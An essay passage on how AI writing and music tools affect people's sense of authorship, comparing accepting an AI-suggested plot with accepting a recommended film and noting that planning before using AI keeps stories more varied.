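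Some people who make something with AI would not have made it otherwise. *Beyond prompt engineering* describes how programs that turn text into music let learners concentrate on the idea of a piece instead of arranging notes and harmonies. Someone who has a tune in mind but can't write music gains an option, even if the result feels less fully her own than a trained composer's work feels to the composer. Studies that compare people's AI-assisted work with what they made alone don't include people like her.

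### Accepting a sentence and accepting a film

A writer who uses a suggested plot and a viewer who watches a recommended film both accept something that software picked. The viewer doesn't expect to have made the film, so if she enjoys it, she loses little by not having found it herself. The writer puts her name on the plot and may want it to express something about her. Even if she freely chooses to use it, understands what the program does and can change her mind, she may still be less of an author than she hoped to be. In that case her autonomy is intact, but she gets less of what she wanted from writing. A manager who lets a program draft a routine email doesn't have this loss, because he didn't care about being its author.

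The writer can also rewrite what she accepts, while the viewer can only stop watching or choose something else. But a suggestion can influence the writer earlier. Most viewers know something about their taste when they open Netflix, whereas a writer may be given a plot before she has thought of one herself, and then she can't tell what she would have written. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by people offered AI ideas were about 5 per cent more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were. This resembles the way predicted ratings pull viewers' own ratings towards them.

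Thinking first offers some protection. Among the students who used AI, those who planned before involving it wrote the most varied stories and took no longer than the others. A viewer can do something similar by deciding what she wants to watch before she looks at the home page.
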